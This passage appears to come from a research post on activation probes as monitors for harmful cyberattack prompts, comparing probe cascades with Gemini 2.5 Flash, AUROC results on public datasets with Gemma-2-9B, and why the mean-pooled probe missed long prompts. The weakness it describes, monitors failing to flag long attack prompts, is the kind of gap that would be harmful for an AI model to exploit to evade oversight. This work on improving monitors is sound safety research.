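Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large. The probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 percent to the language model. Running the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model.

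The comparison probably makes linear probes look worse than they are. Kramár and colleagues also tested their methods on public datasets using Gemma-2-9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression probes from earlier work. On one ethics dataset, their probe scored 0.67 and the earlier probes scored 0.99. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters.

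Their best probes reached 0.975 on the same datasets. A better-trained linear probe would therefore remove about four-fifths of the apparent advantage over their own linear probe. The same problem may have affected the cyberattack results.

The threshold may also have contributed. Kramár and colleagues chose it using short prompts, and the mean-pooled probe flagged almost no long prompts of either kind. A separate threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks. Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe built from class means, so the Gemini results show that pooling and training settings matter, but not whether class means would have beaten logistic regression.
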